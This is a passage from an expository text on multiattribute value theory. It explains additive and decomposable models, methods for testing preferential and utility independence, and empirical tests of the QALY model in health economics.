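Penalties, unlike bonuses, can make an improvement lower an option's value. This happens when a penalty grows faster than the value of the levels that cause it. Suppose a high top speed adds 1 point to a car's value, but incurs a penalty of 0.7 if the car also has good acceleration and another 0.7 if it has a powerful engine. High speed then adds 0.3 to a car with only one of these features, but subtracts 0.4 from a car with both.

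Checking each pair of dimensions separately would not reveal this. *MUSA-INT* (Angilella, Corrente and colleagues, 2013), which uses the same formula to study customer satisfaction, therefore requires the value to rise over every group of dimensions. This leads to a very large number of inequalities, so the paper at first assumes that each dimension interacts with at most one other, in which case checking pairs is enough. The assumption also keeps the model simple, but it excludes a buyer who values a garden more if it is sunny and also values it more if it is away from the road.

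Because the total may never fall when a level improves, this model cannot represent the diner's preferences over wines. It is a two-additive model of the kind covered by Grabisch and Labreuche's theorem, and the theorem has an awkward consequence for it. When each dimension has finitely many levels, an analyst can rewrite any penalty as part of a bonus. For example,

x + y − min(x, y) = max(x, y).

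The left side is two separate values and a penalty for redundancy. The right side is a single function that never falls, so it qualifies as a bonus. Both sides give every option the same value, so no choice could show which description is correct. To fix the meaning of "bonus" and "penalty", the analyst can require both to be 0 whenever either dimension is at its worst level. The maximum fails this requirement because it equals x when y = 0, so only the version with the penalty remains.

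As with double counting, a correlation between two dimensions is not evidence about preferences, although it is sometimes given as a reason to expect a bonus or a penalty. Corrente and colleagues expect a penalty for top speed and acceleration because fast cars usually accelerate well, and a bonus for speed and price because fast cars are usually expensive. Angilella and colleagues similarly argue that low prices and special offers overlap because cheap supermarkets often have many offers. A penalty for top speed and acceleration is justified only if good acceleration is worth less to the buyer in a fast car than in a slow one.

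### The decomposable model

Krantz and his co-authors took a different route in *Foundations of Measurement*. Their decomposable model gives each option the value

V = F(v₁(x₁), …, vₙ(xₙ)),

where F can be any function that rises strictly whenever one of its inputs rises. If a value function exists at all, preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy weak independence. The functions v₁ to vₙ only have to put the levels on each dimension in order, and F does the rest. The home-buyer's formula is an example, since it rises with garden, closeness and sun, and so are additive models.

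The model is general because it puts almost no restrictions on F. With ten dimensions of five levels each there are 9,765,625 options, and F can rank them in any order that places an option above those it dominates. Someone who knows only that a person's preferences are decomposable can eliminate dominated options, as the consultant did with the first office, but can't predict any trade-offs. To do that, an analyst has to choose a particular F. Grabisch and Labreuche mention the Choquet integral as a versatile choice, though it requires the dimensions to share a common scale.

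A generalised additive model with small groups limits how many dimensions can interact at once, but the levels within a group can interact in any way, including reversals. In the decomposable model, all the dimensions can interact at once, but none of them can have reversals. The diner's preferences therefore fit the generalised additive model but not the decomposable one. Preferences with an interaction among all ten dimensions might fit the decomposable model, but would fit a generalised additive model only if one group contained every dimension.

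### Whether the model can be wrong

The main objection is that a model able to fit every preference explains none of them. If one group contains all the dimensions, its table can list the values of any value function, so every complete and transitive preference over finitely many options fits some generalised additive model. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, count it as an advantage that the model covers both utility functions with no internal structure and fully additive ones.

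The objection succeeds against the claim that someone's preferences are generalised additive only if the claim doesn't specify the groups. Suppose the diner's groups are main course with wine, and dessert alone. The ranking of desserts must then be the same after every main course, so a diner who wants fruit after beef and cake after fish refutes the claim. If the groups are main course with wine and main course with dessert, that diner fits, but the ranking of desserts after beef must still be the same with red wine as with white. An analyst who adds another group after every answer that doesn't fit loses this defence, because each added group removes some of the predictions that could have failed.

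Larger groups do leave less to test. Suppose there are three dimensions, each with a good level (1) and a bad level (0), and the model has a table for every pair. Compare two lists of options:

111, 100, 010, 001 and 000, 011, 101, 110.

Each combination of levels on two dimensions appears once in each list, so both lists must have the same total value, whatever numbers are in the tables. But someone who judges every option by its worst level likes 111 and finds the other seven equally bad. The first list would need a higher total than the second on any scale, so no sum over pairs can reproduce these preferences.

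But a person who ranks the eight options without ties, and who always prefers a good level to a bad one, can never violate the requirement that the two lists have equal totals. The best option, 111, is on the first list, and the next two are on the second because both have two good levels. An analyst can therefore always make the totals equal by widening or narrowing the gaps between neighbouring options in the ranking, so the claim that only pairs interact does not restrict how such a person can rank these eight options.

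Gambles provide a sharper test. Suppose one gamble gives an equal chance of each option on the first list, and another gives an equal chance of each option on the second. A person who maximises expected utility must find the two equally good if only pairs of dimensions interact. If such a person strictly prefers one gamble, the three dimensions interact in a way that no set of tables for pairs can represent.

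## How independence is tested

To test preferential independence, an analyst changes a level that two options share and checks whether the person's preference between them changes. A single lasting reversal rules out every additive model on those dimensions. Consistent answers are weaker evidence for independence, because an analyst can try only some of the levels and some ways of asking make people look more consistent than they are.

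### An interview

In the home-buyer's value function, x + y + z + 2xz, a unit of garden (x) is 100 square metres, a unit of closeness (y) is 10 minutes off the commute, and sun (z) runs from 0 in constant shade to 1 in full sun. The analyst, who doesn't know this formula, starts with two homes in constant shade. The first has no garden and a 30-minute commute, and the second has 100 square metres of garden. The analyst asks what commute would make the second home exactly as good as the first, and the buyer says 40 minutes. The analyst then asks whether the homes would still be equally good if both were in full sun, with the same gardens and commutes. The buyer now prefers the home with the garden and would accept a commute of up to an hour for it.

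The garden is worth 10 minutes of commuting if it is shaded and 30 if it is sunny, so garden and commute are not preferentially independent of sun. The analyst can now ask why, and the answer may reveal a missing attribute, such as the harvest. Smith and Dyer ask in general terms whether trade-offs between two attributes depend on the levels of the others. Most people would find that question hard to answer in the abstract, so it is better to ask them about complete homes.

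Starting from an exact match makes the test sensitive, since even a small change in the trade-off will lead people to prefer one option, but a small mistake in the match will have the same effect. The same "match and check" procedure led to false rejections in an experiment by von Winterfeldt (1976), reported in *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences*. Eighteen students and staff at the University of Southern California considered bundles of gasoline and ground beef, and coin-toss gambles for them. They adjusted an amount until two options were equally good, then compared the options again with nine different combinations of shared amounts. They tended to prefer the option they had adjusted, whatever the shared amounts were. Von Winterfeldt suggests that they had either matched the options wrongly or changed their preferences afterwards.

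A real violation makes the preference depend on the shared level, whereas this bias is the same at every level. To tell them apart, the analyst can repeat the original question with both homes in the shade. If the buyer now prefers the home with the garden in that case too, the 40-minute match was wrong, and that error may account for part of the shift seen with both homes in the sun. Having the buyer adjust the other home's commute half the time also helps.

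### Choosing pairs and levels

Gorman's theorem on overlapping groups reduces the work because only neighbouring pairs need to be tested. In *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) assessed a utility function for members of a consulting firm with ten attributes, covering personal, professional and financial goals. With ten attributes, testing each of the nine neighbouring pairs against the other eight attributes, one at a time, takes 9 matches and 72 follow-up questions. Testing all 45 pairs would take 45 matches and 360 follow-up questions.

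A sensible first step is to change the shared level from the worst to the best in its realistic range, because a dependence is likely to be easiest to see over the largest change. This can miss a trade-off that is the same at both ends but different in between, so the analyst should also test a middle level. For example, a buyer may care little about a garden in deep shade, where nothing grows, or in scorching sun, where plants die, but a lot about one in moderate sun.

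Changing several of the attribute levels that both options share at once requires fewer questions, but it can hide two dependences that offset each other. Suppose a garden is worth more in the sun and less next to a public park. Moving both homes in a comparison from a shady street without a park to a sunny street with one may then leave the trade-off involving the garden unchanged.

### Repeated choices

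Exact matches are hard to judge, so researchers sometimes ask only for choices. In Treadwell (1998), *Tests of Preferential Independence in the QALY Model*, people compared 30-year health profiles. If two profiles have the same health in one year, changing it in the same way in both should not reverse the preference between them. The first experiment used 27 such tests with 98 people, and the second added 15 tests designed to be more sensitive to violations.

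Whether a test detects dependence depends on the pair of options it offers. For the home-buyer, a garden is worth 10 minutes of commuting time in the shade and 30 in the sun. A choice between a garden and a commute 20 minutes shorter reveals the dependence, because the buyer takes the shorter commute in the shade and the garden in the sun. If the difference in commute is 40 minutes, the buyer takes the shorter commute in both cases, and the test misses the threefold change in the garden's value.

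People also answer the same question differently on different occasions. If someone has a stable preference but picks the wrong option with probability e, two answers will disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), even if independence holds. To measure this error, the analyst needs to repeat some choices exactly. *New tests of QALYs when health varies over time* (Bleichrodt and Filko, 2008) reports an experiment on gambles over future health that repeated the first choice in each series of questions. People reversed that choice 11.3% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate of about 6%. The paper adds that reversal rates of up to 33% are common in choice experiments. A 33% reversal rate would mean an error rate of about 21%.

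If changing the shared level produces no more reversals than repeating the same question unchanged, the reversals are not evidence against independence. Their direction matters too, because random errors at a constant rate produce equal numbers each way on average. Suppose 18 of 100 people switch from the shorter commute to the garden when both homes become sunny, and 6 switch the other way. Such errors alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

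Unequal error rates can produce such a split even when independence holds. Suppose everyone prefers the shorter commute at every level of sun, but people choose wrongly 5% of the time in the shade and 20% of the time in the sun. On average, 19% will switch to the garden between shade and sun, and 4% will switch away from it. The analyst can detect the unequal error rates only by repeating the same choices at each level of sun.

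### People who ignore what the options share

Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2011), in *Utility Independence of Multiattribute Utility Theory is Equivalent to Standard Sequence Invariance*, warn that direct tests encourage people to simplify the task by ignoring attribute levels that the options share, before they have considered what they really prefer. For example, a buyer comparing two sunny homes may stop thinking about sun. People who simplify in this way give answers that support independence whatever their preferences are. If they simplify real choices in the same way, an additive model may predict those choices well, but it can still fail when the options have no level in common.

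To discourage people from ignoring the health states common to both options, Bleichrodt and Filko never asked the two halves of a test one after the other. They admit that some people may have ignored those states anyway. Another precaution is to ask people to rate or price one home at a time, which leaves no shared level to ignore.

For gambles, Bleichrodt and colleagues propose a test based on standard sequences, which are levels spaced equally in value. Suppose a coin toss gives a person 45 years in full health on heads and 10 years with back pain on tails. The analyst lowers the 45 years to 40 and asks how many years with back pain would make up for the loss. If the answer is 14, the analyst asks the same question starting from 14 years, and the answer may be 19. The steps from 10 to 14 and from 14 to 19 then have equal value, because each makes up for the same loss.

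Next, the analyst replaces back pain with migraine and adjusts the years on heads so that the first step again goes from 10 to 14. If the second step doesn't end at 19, the spacing depends on the health state, and utility independence fails. Each question involves two health states instead of one, so people are less likely to ignore health. Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that utility independence holds exactly when preferences pass this test at all levels and also satisfy preferential independence, which therefore still has to be tested separately.

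Double cancellation, the condition on three comparisons that every additive model of two dimensions satisfies, can be tested without gambles. The analyst takes three levels of each dimension, writes the nine combinations on cards, and asks the person to rank them. If the order of the levels on each dimension is the same whatever the level of the other, the analyst then checks double cancellation. The options in each of its three comparisons differ on both dimensions, so they have no common level to ignore.

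This test is easy to pass by chance. Someone who picked at random among the rankings that pass the check on single dimensions would satisfy double cancellation six times out of seven. A single slip can also cause a false rejection. In the ranking that illustrated double cancellation, swapping the seventh and eighth options removes the violation. The analyst should ask about such close comparisons again before drawing a conclusion.

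### Searching for an additive model

An analyst can collect a set of preferences and have a computer check whether any additive model fits them all, instead of testing one condition at a time. The home-buyer's formula gives the following three answers. The homes in each row differ in garden, commute and sun, so the buyer has to consider all three.

| Answer | Preferred home | Value | Other home | Value |
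|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No garden, 10 minutes, shade | 6 | 100 m², 60 minutes, full sun | 5 |
| 2 | 100 m², 60 minutes, half sun | 3.5 | 200 m², 70 minutes, shade | 2 |
| 3 | 200 m², 70 minutes, full sun | 7 | No garden, 10 minutes, half sun | 6.5 |

Let f, g and h be the unknown functions for garden, commute and sun. An additive model would have to satisfy

f(0) + g(10) + h(shade) > f(100) + g(60) + h(full);

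f(100) + g(60) + h(half) > f(200) + g(70) + h(shade);

f(200) + g(70) + h(full) > f(0) + g(10) + h(half).

If we add the three inequalities, every term appears once on each side, so a number would have to be greater than itself. No additive model can fit these answers, whatever functions it uses.

In the linear programme, the analyst sets the value of the worst possible option to 0 and the best to 1, requires each preferred option's value to exceed the other's by at least ε, and maximises ε. If the largest ε is positive, an additive model fits the answers. If it is zero or negative, or if the programme has no solution, no additive model fits them. The UTA method, which Greco also describes, instead adds error terms to the options' values and minimises their total. A total of zero means an additive model fits, and a larger total means a worse fit.

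If a buyer has given 30 answers, the analyst can find which of them conflict by removing one at a time and running the programme again. If the remaining answers still conflict, the analyst leaves that answer out for good, and otherwise puts it back. After one pass through the list, the answers that remain still conflict, but dropping any one of them would remove the conflict. The three answers in the table conflict in this way, since an additive model fits any two of them.

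This method may miss a smaller conflict elsewhere in the list. To find the smallest, the analyst can try every pair of answers and then every set of three, which for 30 answers means at most 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. For longer lists, integer programming, a version of linear programming with yes-or-no variables, is faster. Strict preferences conflict exactly when the analyst can multiply their inequalities by non-negative numbers, not all zero, and add them so that every term cancels. In the example, all the multipliers are 1. Integer programming can find the solution with the fewest positive multipliers. Any further requirement, such as that more garden is never worse, becomes another inequality. The buyer can then reconsider the few answers in the smallest conflict instead of all 30.

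The programme gives false support to additivity when the questions were too easy a test. If the buyer had given only two of the three answers, an additive model would have fitted. The analyst can use what Greco calls necessary preferences to help choose harder questions. One option is necessarily preferred to another if every additive model that fits the answers so far ranks it higher. Adding the first two inequalities shows that all such models rank the home with no garden, a 10-minute commute and half sun above the one with a 200-square-metre garden, a 70-minute commute and full sun. The buyer's third answer reverses that ranking, so it refutes them all. When the models that fit disagree about which of two options is better, at least one of them will agree with the buyer whichever option the buyer strictly prefers, so that question cannot refute additivity.

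### Asking about the size of an improvement

To test difference independence, an analyst can also ask whether adding a garden improves a shaded home as much as a sunny one. If improvements on every dimension are the same size whatever the levels of the other dimensions, the value function is a sum, and preferential independence also holds. Failing this test does not settle whether preferential independence holds, since preferences that follow Smith and Dyer's formula for the value of a life fail it but satisfy preferential independence.

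Ensslin, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *Constructivist multi-criteria model to support the management of occupational accident risks*, used this kind of test at a Brazilian company that makes prefabricated concrete. Their model has 58 criteria, each with a "neutral" and a "good" reference level. They checked whether going from neutral to good on one criterion was equally attractive regardless of performance on the others. They report that every pair of criteria passed, which would be 1,653 pairs, but they don't give the wording of the questions or the answers. A test that uses only these two levels would also miss interactions that appear only below neutral or above good.

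People's judgments of how strongly they prefer one option to another may not fit any additive model. In Birnbaum, Thompson and Bean (1997), *Testing Interval Independence Versus Configural Weighting Using Judgments of Strength of Preference*, people chose between coin-toss gambles for money and rated how strongly they preferred their choice. Their ratings violated interval independence, under which the judged difference between two gambles should not depend on a prize they share. Such a violation need not change which gamble people prefer.

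### Interactions that disappear on another scale

When people have rated many options, researchers often fit a regression that includes the product of two dimensions and check whether the product's coefficient differs from zero. For example, if a buyer rates four homes that differ only in garden and sun, the regression includes the product of garden and sun.

| | Shade | Full sun | Gain from sun |
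|---|---|---|---|
| No garden | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Garden | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| No garden, logarithm of rating | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| Garden, logarithm of rating | 1.48 | 1.78 | 0.30 |

If shade and no garden are coded as 0, and full sun and a garden as 1, the coefficient of the product of the two variables is 60 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 20 for the ratings and zero for their logarithms. Taking logarithms eliminates the interaction without changing the order of the homes, so the interaction is removable. It reflects the size of the ratings and is not evidence against preferential independence.

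| | Shade | Full sun |
|---|---|---|
| No garden | 10 | 40 |
| Garden | 30 | 20 |

This buyer prefers sun when there is no garden and shade when there is one, perhaps because gardening in the heat is unpleasant. Any rescaling that keeps the order of the ratings will keep this reversal, so no sum can represent it. Rescaling also fails if sun makes no difference without a garden but raises the rating with one, because in a sum, sun must add the same amount in both cases.

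Rescaling the values in a two-by-two table can always remove an interaction unless a preference reverses or disappears. With a third dimension, rescaling may not be enough. For example, taking logarithms removes the home-buyer's interaction between garden and sun only while closeness to work is fixed.

A regression can test for this when each dimension runs from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best and has a straight-line effect at any fixed levels of the others. The test divides the coefficient of each product term by the coefficients of both its dimensions. If preferences are independent, this ratio must be the same for every pair. The home-buyer's coefficients are 0.2 for each dimension and 0.4 for the product of garden and sun, so the ratio is 10 for that pair and 0 for the other two. Testing whether these ratios are equal is therefore more informative than testing whether the product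 coefficients are zero.

Safari, Mohamed and He (2026), in *Axioms of Diagnostic Urgency*, study how urgently emergency doctors should check a possible diagnosis, given how bad the outcome is if they miss it, how much of the harm is permanent, how much treatment helps, and how quickly treatment loses its effect. They assume these four factors are preferentially independent and derive an additive score. In hospital data on 37 conditions, however, five of the six pairwise product terms were significant predictors of mortality, and adding all six raised the share of variance explained from 0.575 to 0.833. Safari and colleagues rightly point out that interactions in the size of an outcome can be consistent with independence, which concerns only order.

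Their own test of independence is weak. For each pair of factors, they split the conditions at the median of one factor and found that the other's association with mortality had the same sign in both halves. But the home-buyer would pass a similar test, even though the home-buyer's trade-offs change with the sun. The test also relies on mortality, which is not a preference about urgency. As Safari and colleagues note, some of the most urgent conditions have low mortality because doctors treat them immediately.

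Asking doctors directly might reveal a violation of independence. How quickly treatment loses its effect matters a great deal when treatment works, but it should not matter when no treatment works. A doctor who agreed would have a preference about the speed of this loss that disappears when no treatment works, and no rescaling could remove that interaction.

Correlated dimensions can also make a regression misleading. If sunny homes tend to have large gardens, and value depends on sun plus the square of garden size, a regression without the squared term may show a false interaction between sun and garden size.

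Using choices instead of ratings doesn't solve the problem of scale. Standard models predict how often people choose an option from how much more they value it than the alternative. A significant product term may therefore mean only that people choose more consistently when garden and sun are both at high levels, without any change in which options they usually prefer.

### Imprecise preferences and sample size

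People often have no exact point of indifference. Bleichrodt and Filko looked for the probability at which two gambles were equally good by halving the interval with each choice until the steps were smaller than 5 percentage points, then taking the midpoint. They estimated that this procedure alone could produce a difference of up to 0.08 between the two halves of a test, though one that large was very unlikely. They used 0.08 as one threshold and added 0.05 for imprecise preferences to get a second, 0.13. Of 57 people, 4 passed all four tests of utility independence with the lower threshold and 14 with the higher one. Raising the threshold reduces the risk of counting hesitation as a violation, but it also makes it easier to miss small violations that are real.

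The same problem affects linear programming. If the analyst enters "about equally good" as an exact equation, a few such answers can rule out every additive model. It is safer to require only that the two values differ by no more than a small amount.

To detect an average shift of δ between the two halves of a test, the number of people needed is roughly

n = ((2.58 + 1.28) × σ/δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the shifts. The constants correspond to a 1% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting the shift. With σ = 0.15 and δ = 0.08, as in Bleichrodt and Filko's power calculation, n is about 52. Detecting a shift half as large would take about 210 people.

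Running many tests increases the risk of a false rejection. If independence holds and the tests are statistically independent, 27 tests at the 5% level have a 75% chance of producing at least one significant result. At the 1% level, which Bleichrodt and Filko used for this reason, the chance is 24%.

A larger sample does not help if people violate independence in opposite directions. If half shift by 0.10 one way and half by the same amount the other way, the average shift is zero and the group appears to satisfy independence, though nobody in it does. When a decision belongs to one person, questioning that person repeatedly is more useful than questioning a large sample of other people.

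## What tests in health have found

Researchers have tested independence more thoroughly in health than in any other field, because health agencies rely on a measure that adds up value over a person's whole life. To count quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), an analyst divides a life into periods, multiplies the length of each by the quality of the person's health, and adds the results. Ten years at full quality, ten at half quality and ten at 0.8 make 23 QALYs. Each period is a dimension, so the sum can match a person's choices between lives only if the periods are preferentially independent. If the sum also has to predict choices between risky treatments, the person's preferences must satisfy additive independence, a stronger condition that applies to gambles.

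Tsuchiya and Dolan (2005), in *The QALY model and individual preferences for health states and health profiles*, reviewed research up to 2002 and found 20 studies with data. In most of these studies, the people interviewed were students or patients, often fewer than 100 of them. Only two of the 20 studies tested preferential independence itself.

### Changing a year that two lives share

Treadwell's comparison of 30-year health profiles was the larger of the two. Preferential independence held in all 27 tests of the first experiment, which had 98 participants, and in most of the 15 more sensitive tests of the second. Tsuchiya and Dolan count 36 passes out of 42 across both experiments, which implies 9 passes in the second.

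These results bear directly on preferential independence because the choices involved no gambles. They also don't depend on how much people discount the future, because a shared year gets the same weight in both profiles. Independence passed all 27 tests, but it could pass a test even if some of the 98 people reversed their preferences. Treadwell concluded that independence "was more commonly satisfied than it was violated". Some people will also appear to keep their preference by chance. If 80% of people pick the first profile in each of two unrelated choices, 68% will appear to have kept their preference.

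Treadwell and two colleagues later gave six choices to 67 outpatients with hepatitis C. Both profiles in a pair ended either in normal health or in death. About two-thirds of the patients satisfied independence. The other third reversed their preferences, but people sometimes reverse that often when given the same choice twice, so random error could account for the whole result.

Some patients said they wanted to get bad states out of the way. An additive model can represent this preference because each period can have its own function. Suppose the second of two years counts 1.1 times as much as the first. A year at 0.5 followed by a year at 0.9 is then worth 1.49, while the same years in the opposite order are worth 1.45. Treadwell's thesis, *Discounting and independence in preferences between health sequences* (1997), reports four experiments. Most people gave more weight to later health,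 and two of the experiments strongly supported independence. An agency that gives later health less weight would be using the wrong discount rate for these people, but it could still use an additive model.

Other patients wanted to be in a fairly good state just before death. This wish could lead to a real violation of preferential independence, because someone who wants the better years last if death follows, but first if recovery follows, will reverse their preference when the shared ending changes.

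Additive preferences can appear non-additive if a test assumes the wrong discount rate. Krabbe and Bonsel asked 104 students, most of them in medicine, to match ten years in a fixed state of health with a mixture of years in the best and worst imaginable states. The best years came first in one version and last in the other. Tsuchiya and Dolan report that two-thirds of the students gave answers that fitted an additive model with a discount rate of 5%. Most of the others preferred to have the best years last, and some of their answers might have fitted an additive model with a different rate.

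### Length and quality of life

When a person's health stays the same for the rest of their life, the QALY model multiplies the quality of that health by the number of years left. The dimensions are then length and quality, and researchers usually test utility independence by checking whether people accept the same risks to improve their health however long they have left.

In 1997 Bleichrodt and Johannesson published a test with 172 students in Sweden and the Netherlands. The students answered standard gambles about states of health lasting 10 or 30 years, followed by death. On average, they valued the states more highly for 10 years than for 30, so utility independence failed for the group. In questions without risk, the same students stated how many years they would give up for full health, and the average share of years given up was about the same for both durations. Their attitude to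 risk therefore seems to have changed with the length of life.

Neither result tests preferential independence, which with only two dimensions requires just that people prefer a better health state at every length of life and a longer life in every health state. The constant share is also weaker evidence than it looks. Stalmeier and colleagues suspected that some people who would accept 5 healthy years in place of 10 in worse health say 10 in place of 20 only because the number in the question doubled.

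Other studies of risk found similar failures. Bala and colleagues interviewed 114 elderly people about states lasting 1 or 20 years. Only about a quarter satisfied utility independence, and the others departed from it in no consistent direction. McNeil and colleagues asked 37 executives and firefighters about losing their speech. On average they accepted a 14% risk of death to avoid it, but none accepted any risk if they had less than five years to live.

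Preferences about very bad states of health are evidence against preferential independence itself. Some people would accept a severe condition for a while but would rather die than live with it beyond a certain time. In a study of 86 students, 58% preferred living 25 years with metastatic breast cancer to living 50 years with it. Assuming they would prefer 50 healthy years to 25, their preference between the two lengths of life reverses when their health changes, so even weak independence fails. The QALY product gives every year in a state the same value, so it can't represent a state that is better than death for 25 years and worse than death after that.

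However, most of these students contradicted themselves. When asked how many healthy years would be as good as each life with cancer, 74% of those who had preferred the shorter life gave fewer healthy years for it than for the longer one. Because the preference changes with the method of asking, it does not rule out an additive model, which would take a lasting reversal. Independence still seems least likely to hold for severe states. Sutherland and colleagues interviewed 20 health professionals, and for some states up to 75% of them set a limit on how long they would want to live that way.

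### Gambles on changing health

In *Tests of utility independence when health varies over time*, Spencer and Robinson (2007) ran two studies with 155 people in total, using standard gambles over five periods of five years. The independence condition held in six of eight tests. In the first study, people answered the two halves of a test one after the other, which makes it easy to notice the shared health and ignore it. Spencer and Robinson repeated three of the five tests in the second study with the order randomised. They did not report results for individuals.

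Bleichrodt and Filko did, and they tested additivity as well as utility independence. They interviewed 60 students in Rotterdam and excluded three, two reasons being a refusal to cooperate and answers that always headed for 0% or 100%. Each life had three periods of 20 years. There were four states of health, K, L, M and N, running from full health to moderate problems, with standard values of 1, 0.85, 0.72 and 0.55. Their first test of additivity used these gambles:

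| | A, with chance p | A, otherwise | B, with chance p | B, otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | M, M, N | M, N, N | K, M, N | N, N, N |
| Second half | M, K, N | M, M, N | K, K, N | N, M, N |

In both halves, A gives state M for the first 20 years, while B gives K with chance p and N otherwise. In the middle period, A and B offer the same states with the same chances. If values add, this period contributes equally to both options, and the student is indifferent when

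V₁(M) = pV₁(K) + (1 − p)V₁(N),

where V₁ is the value of health in the first period. The same p should therefore solve both halves. A student who badly wants some time in full health might answer differently. Only B offers any in the first half, but both options offer the same chance of it in the second, so this student would need a higher p to accept B.

Earlier tests assumed that people maximise expected utility. This test also works if a student treats a probability of 0.6 as 0.5, because the same distortion applies in both halves. It would not work for someone who weighs losses more heavily than gains.

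As a group, the students passed the tests of additivity. Their median answers to the two halves were very close in all three tests, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The results for individual students look quite different. The table groups the 57 students by how many tests they failed. A student failed a test if the two probabilities differed by more than 0.08 or, on the looser standard, by more than 0.13.

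| Tests failed | Additivity, 0.08 | Additivity, 0.13 | Utility independence, 0.08 | Utility independence, 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 14 |
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 21 |
| 2 | 22 | 21 | 23 | 15 |
| 3 | 19 | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| 4 | – | – | 2 | 0 |

Only 4 of the 57 students passed all three tests of additivity under the strict standard, and 12 passed under the looser one. Noise in the answers explains part of this. When the students answered two of the questions again, their answers typically changed by 0.06 on one and 0.04 on the other. If 30% of people change their answer to an identical question by more than 0.08, only about 20 of the 57 would pass all three tests even if additivity held perfectly.

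Correlations allow a fairer comparison, because noise also lowers them when a question is repeated. Answers to an identical question asked twice had a correlation of 0.63, while the correlations between the two halves of the additivity tests were only 0.27, 0.30 and 0.52. Many students therefore seem to have cared about how health in different periods was combined.

Individuals did better on utility independence, with 35 of the 57 passing at least three of the four tests on the looser standard. The group failed one of the four, which is also evidence against additivity for the group, since additivity implies utility independence. But this evidence may be weak, because the group's answers to one of the repeated questions also shifted significantly, from a median of 0.62 to 0.60.

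None of these failures refutes preferential independence. A student who satisfies utility independence but not additivity has a multiplicative utility function. If the function's terms are positive, the student's trade-offs between two periods do not depend on the third.

### When individual violations cancel out

A group can satisfy additivity on average while most of its members violate it. Suppose half of a population values health levels a and b in two periods at a + b + 0.4ab, and the other half values them at a + b − 0.4ab. The average is a + b, as the QALY model requires. The average value is therefore 1.2 both for a life with health of 1 and then 0.2 and for a life with 0.6 in both periods. But the first half of the population prefers the steady life, by 1.34 to 1.28, and the second half prefers the uneven one, by 1.12 to 1.06.

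A health agency that wants to maximise average utility can correctly use the additive model here, but a doctor who uses it to advise one patient will miss what that patient wants. Throughout Tsuchiya and Dolan's review, the QALY assumptions likewise did much better for averages than for individuals. Because policy normally uses averages, they leave open whether doing better on average is good enough.

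*A test of the QALY model when health varies over time* (Spencer, 2003) reports an experiment in which 29 members of the public compared two gambles. One was a coin toss between the best health in both periods and the worst health in both periods. The other was a coin toss between the best health followed by the worst and the worst followed by the best. Additivity requires indifference, because each gamble gives a 50% chance of each state in each period. Thirteen people chose the first gamble, 15 chose the second, and one was indifferent. This nearly even split could mean that people had strong preferences in opposite directions, or that they had no real preference and picked at random. Spencer calls this kind of test equivocal, although her other test rejected additivity for individuals.

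Whether violations cancel depends on who is in the sample. If three-quarters of the population in the example had the positive interaction, the average would be a + b + 0.2ab, and adding would undervalue steady health. Gandjour and Gafni (2010), in *The additive utility assumption of the QALY model revisited*, objected that a survey of students could not support a general claim about the population. Bleichrodt and Filko (2010) replied that the objection rested on a misunderstanding of empirical research, since no study can test every case. Their reply is a fair defence of testing a theory on students but a less convincing defence of using averages, because students and older patients could have the same kinds of preference in different proportions.

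Gandjour and Gafni also argued that people could pass the test of additivity at every level and still violate the QALY model. They claimed that additivity would force every interaction coefficient in their own formula to be zero. The full reply, reprinted in Filko's thesis, gives a counterexample in which a coefficient is nonzero but the formula still reduces to a sum, u(a) + 2u(b) + 2u(c). The counterexample is valid, and an earlier theorem shows that the tested condition implies a sum when exact matches can be found by varying health states. The experiment varied probabilities instead, and Bleichrodt and Filko acknowledge that nobody has settled whether the theorem also holds in that case.

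USC Schaeffer Center (2025) criticised the Health Economics Methods Advisory, a group that advises on how to assess treatments, for ignoring evidence against QALYs. In the Center's view, this evidence implies that QALYs systematically fail to capture key aspects of individual preferences. The experiments on changing health support the claim that QALYs fail to capture individual preferences, but the violations they found mostly had no common direction. The evidence that values fall as a health state lasts longer better supports the claim that the failure is systematic.

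### Whole lives and the sum of their parts

Another way to test additivity is to have people value a whole life directly and compare that value with the sum of the values they give to its parts. Richardson and colleagues did this with 63 women who did not have breast cancer. The women valued three states of the disease, then a life that passed through all three, each worse than the last, and ended in death. The sum was 30–50% higher than the direct value. The researchers suggested that knowing that death is coming makes the earlier years less enjoyable.

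Studies have had mixed results when testing whether the value of a sequence of health states equals the sum of the values of its stages, weighted by length. Kuppermann and colleagues asked 121 pregnant women about sequences of prenatal tests and their outcomes, and found that the two values differed. MacKeigan and colleagues found no significant difference for 89 patients comparing diabetes treatments, though the states may have been too similar to reveal one. Bleichrodt and Filko note that the method has to assume a discount rate, and that people may simplify when they value a complicated life in ways they would not for a single state. Either could produce a discrepancy without any interaction between the stages.

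Jacko, Sainfort and Kongnakorn, in *Preference Measurement for Multistate Health Profiles*, looked for the interaction more directly. They asked students to rate a future state of health after imagining different current ones, and concluded that the rating strongly depends on current health. In one set of eight scenarios, students rated a future state that they had rated at about 0.70 on its own. Seven of the average ratings were between 0.64 and 0.67. The eighth, for moving to this state after one year in perfect health, was 0.41. After ten years in perfect health, the average was 0.66.

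That single low rating accounts for most of the dependence in this set. It is hard to explain, because many students said they had paid little attention to whether the current state lasted one year or ten. In a separate experiment, 78 students traded years of life for better health instead of giving ratings. Current health had a significant effect for only one of the three future states, for which the averages ranged from 0.51 to 0.57.

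All these comparisons concern additivity. A life can be worth less than the sum of the values of its parts even if the preference between two lives never reverses when the health the two lives have in common changes.

### Problems within one state of health

A single state of health also has several dimensions. The EQ-5D, a questionnaire that many agencies use to calculate QALYs, has five: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version has three levels for each dimension, which gives 243 possible states, and the newer EQ-5D-5L has five, which gives 3,125. Researchers ask members of the public to value some of these states, then fit a formula, called a value set, that gives a value for every state.

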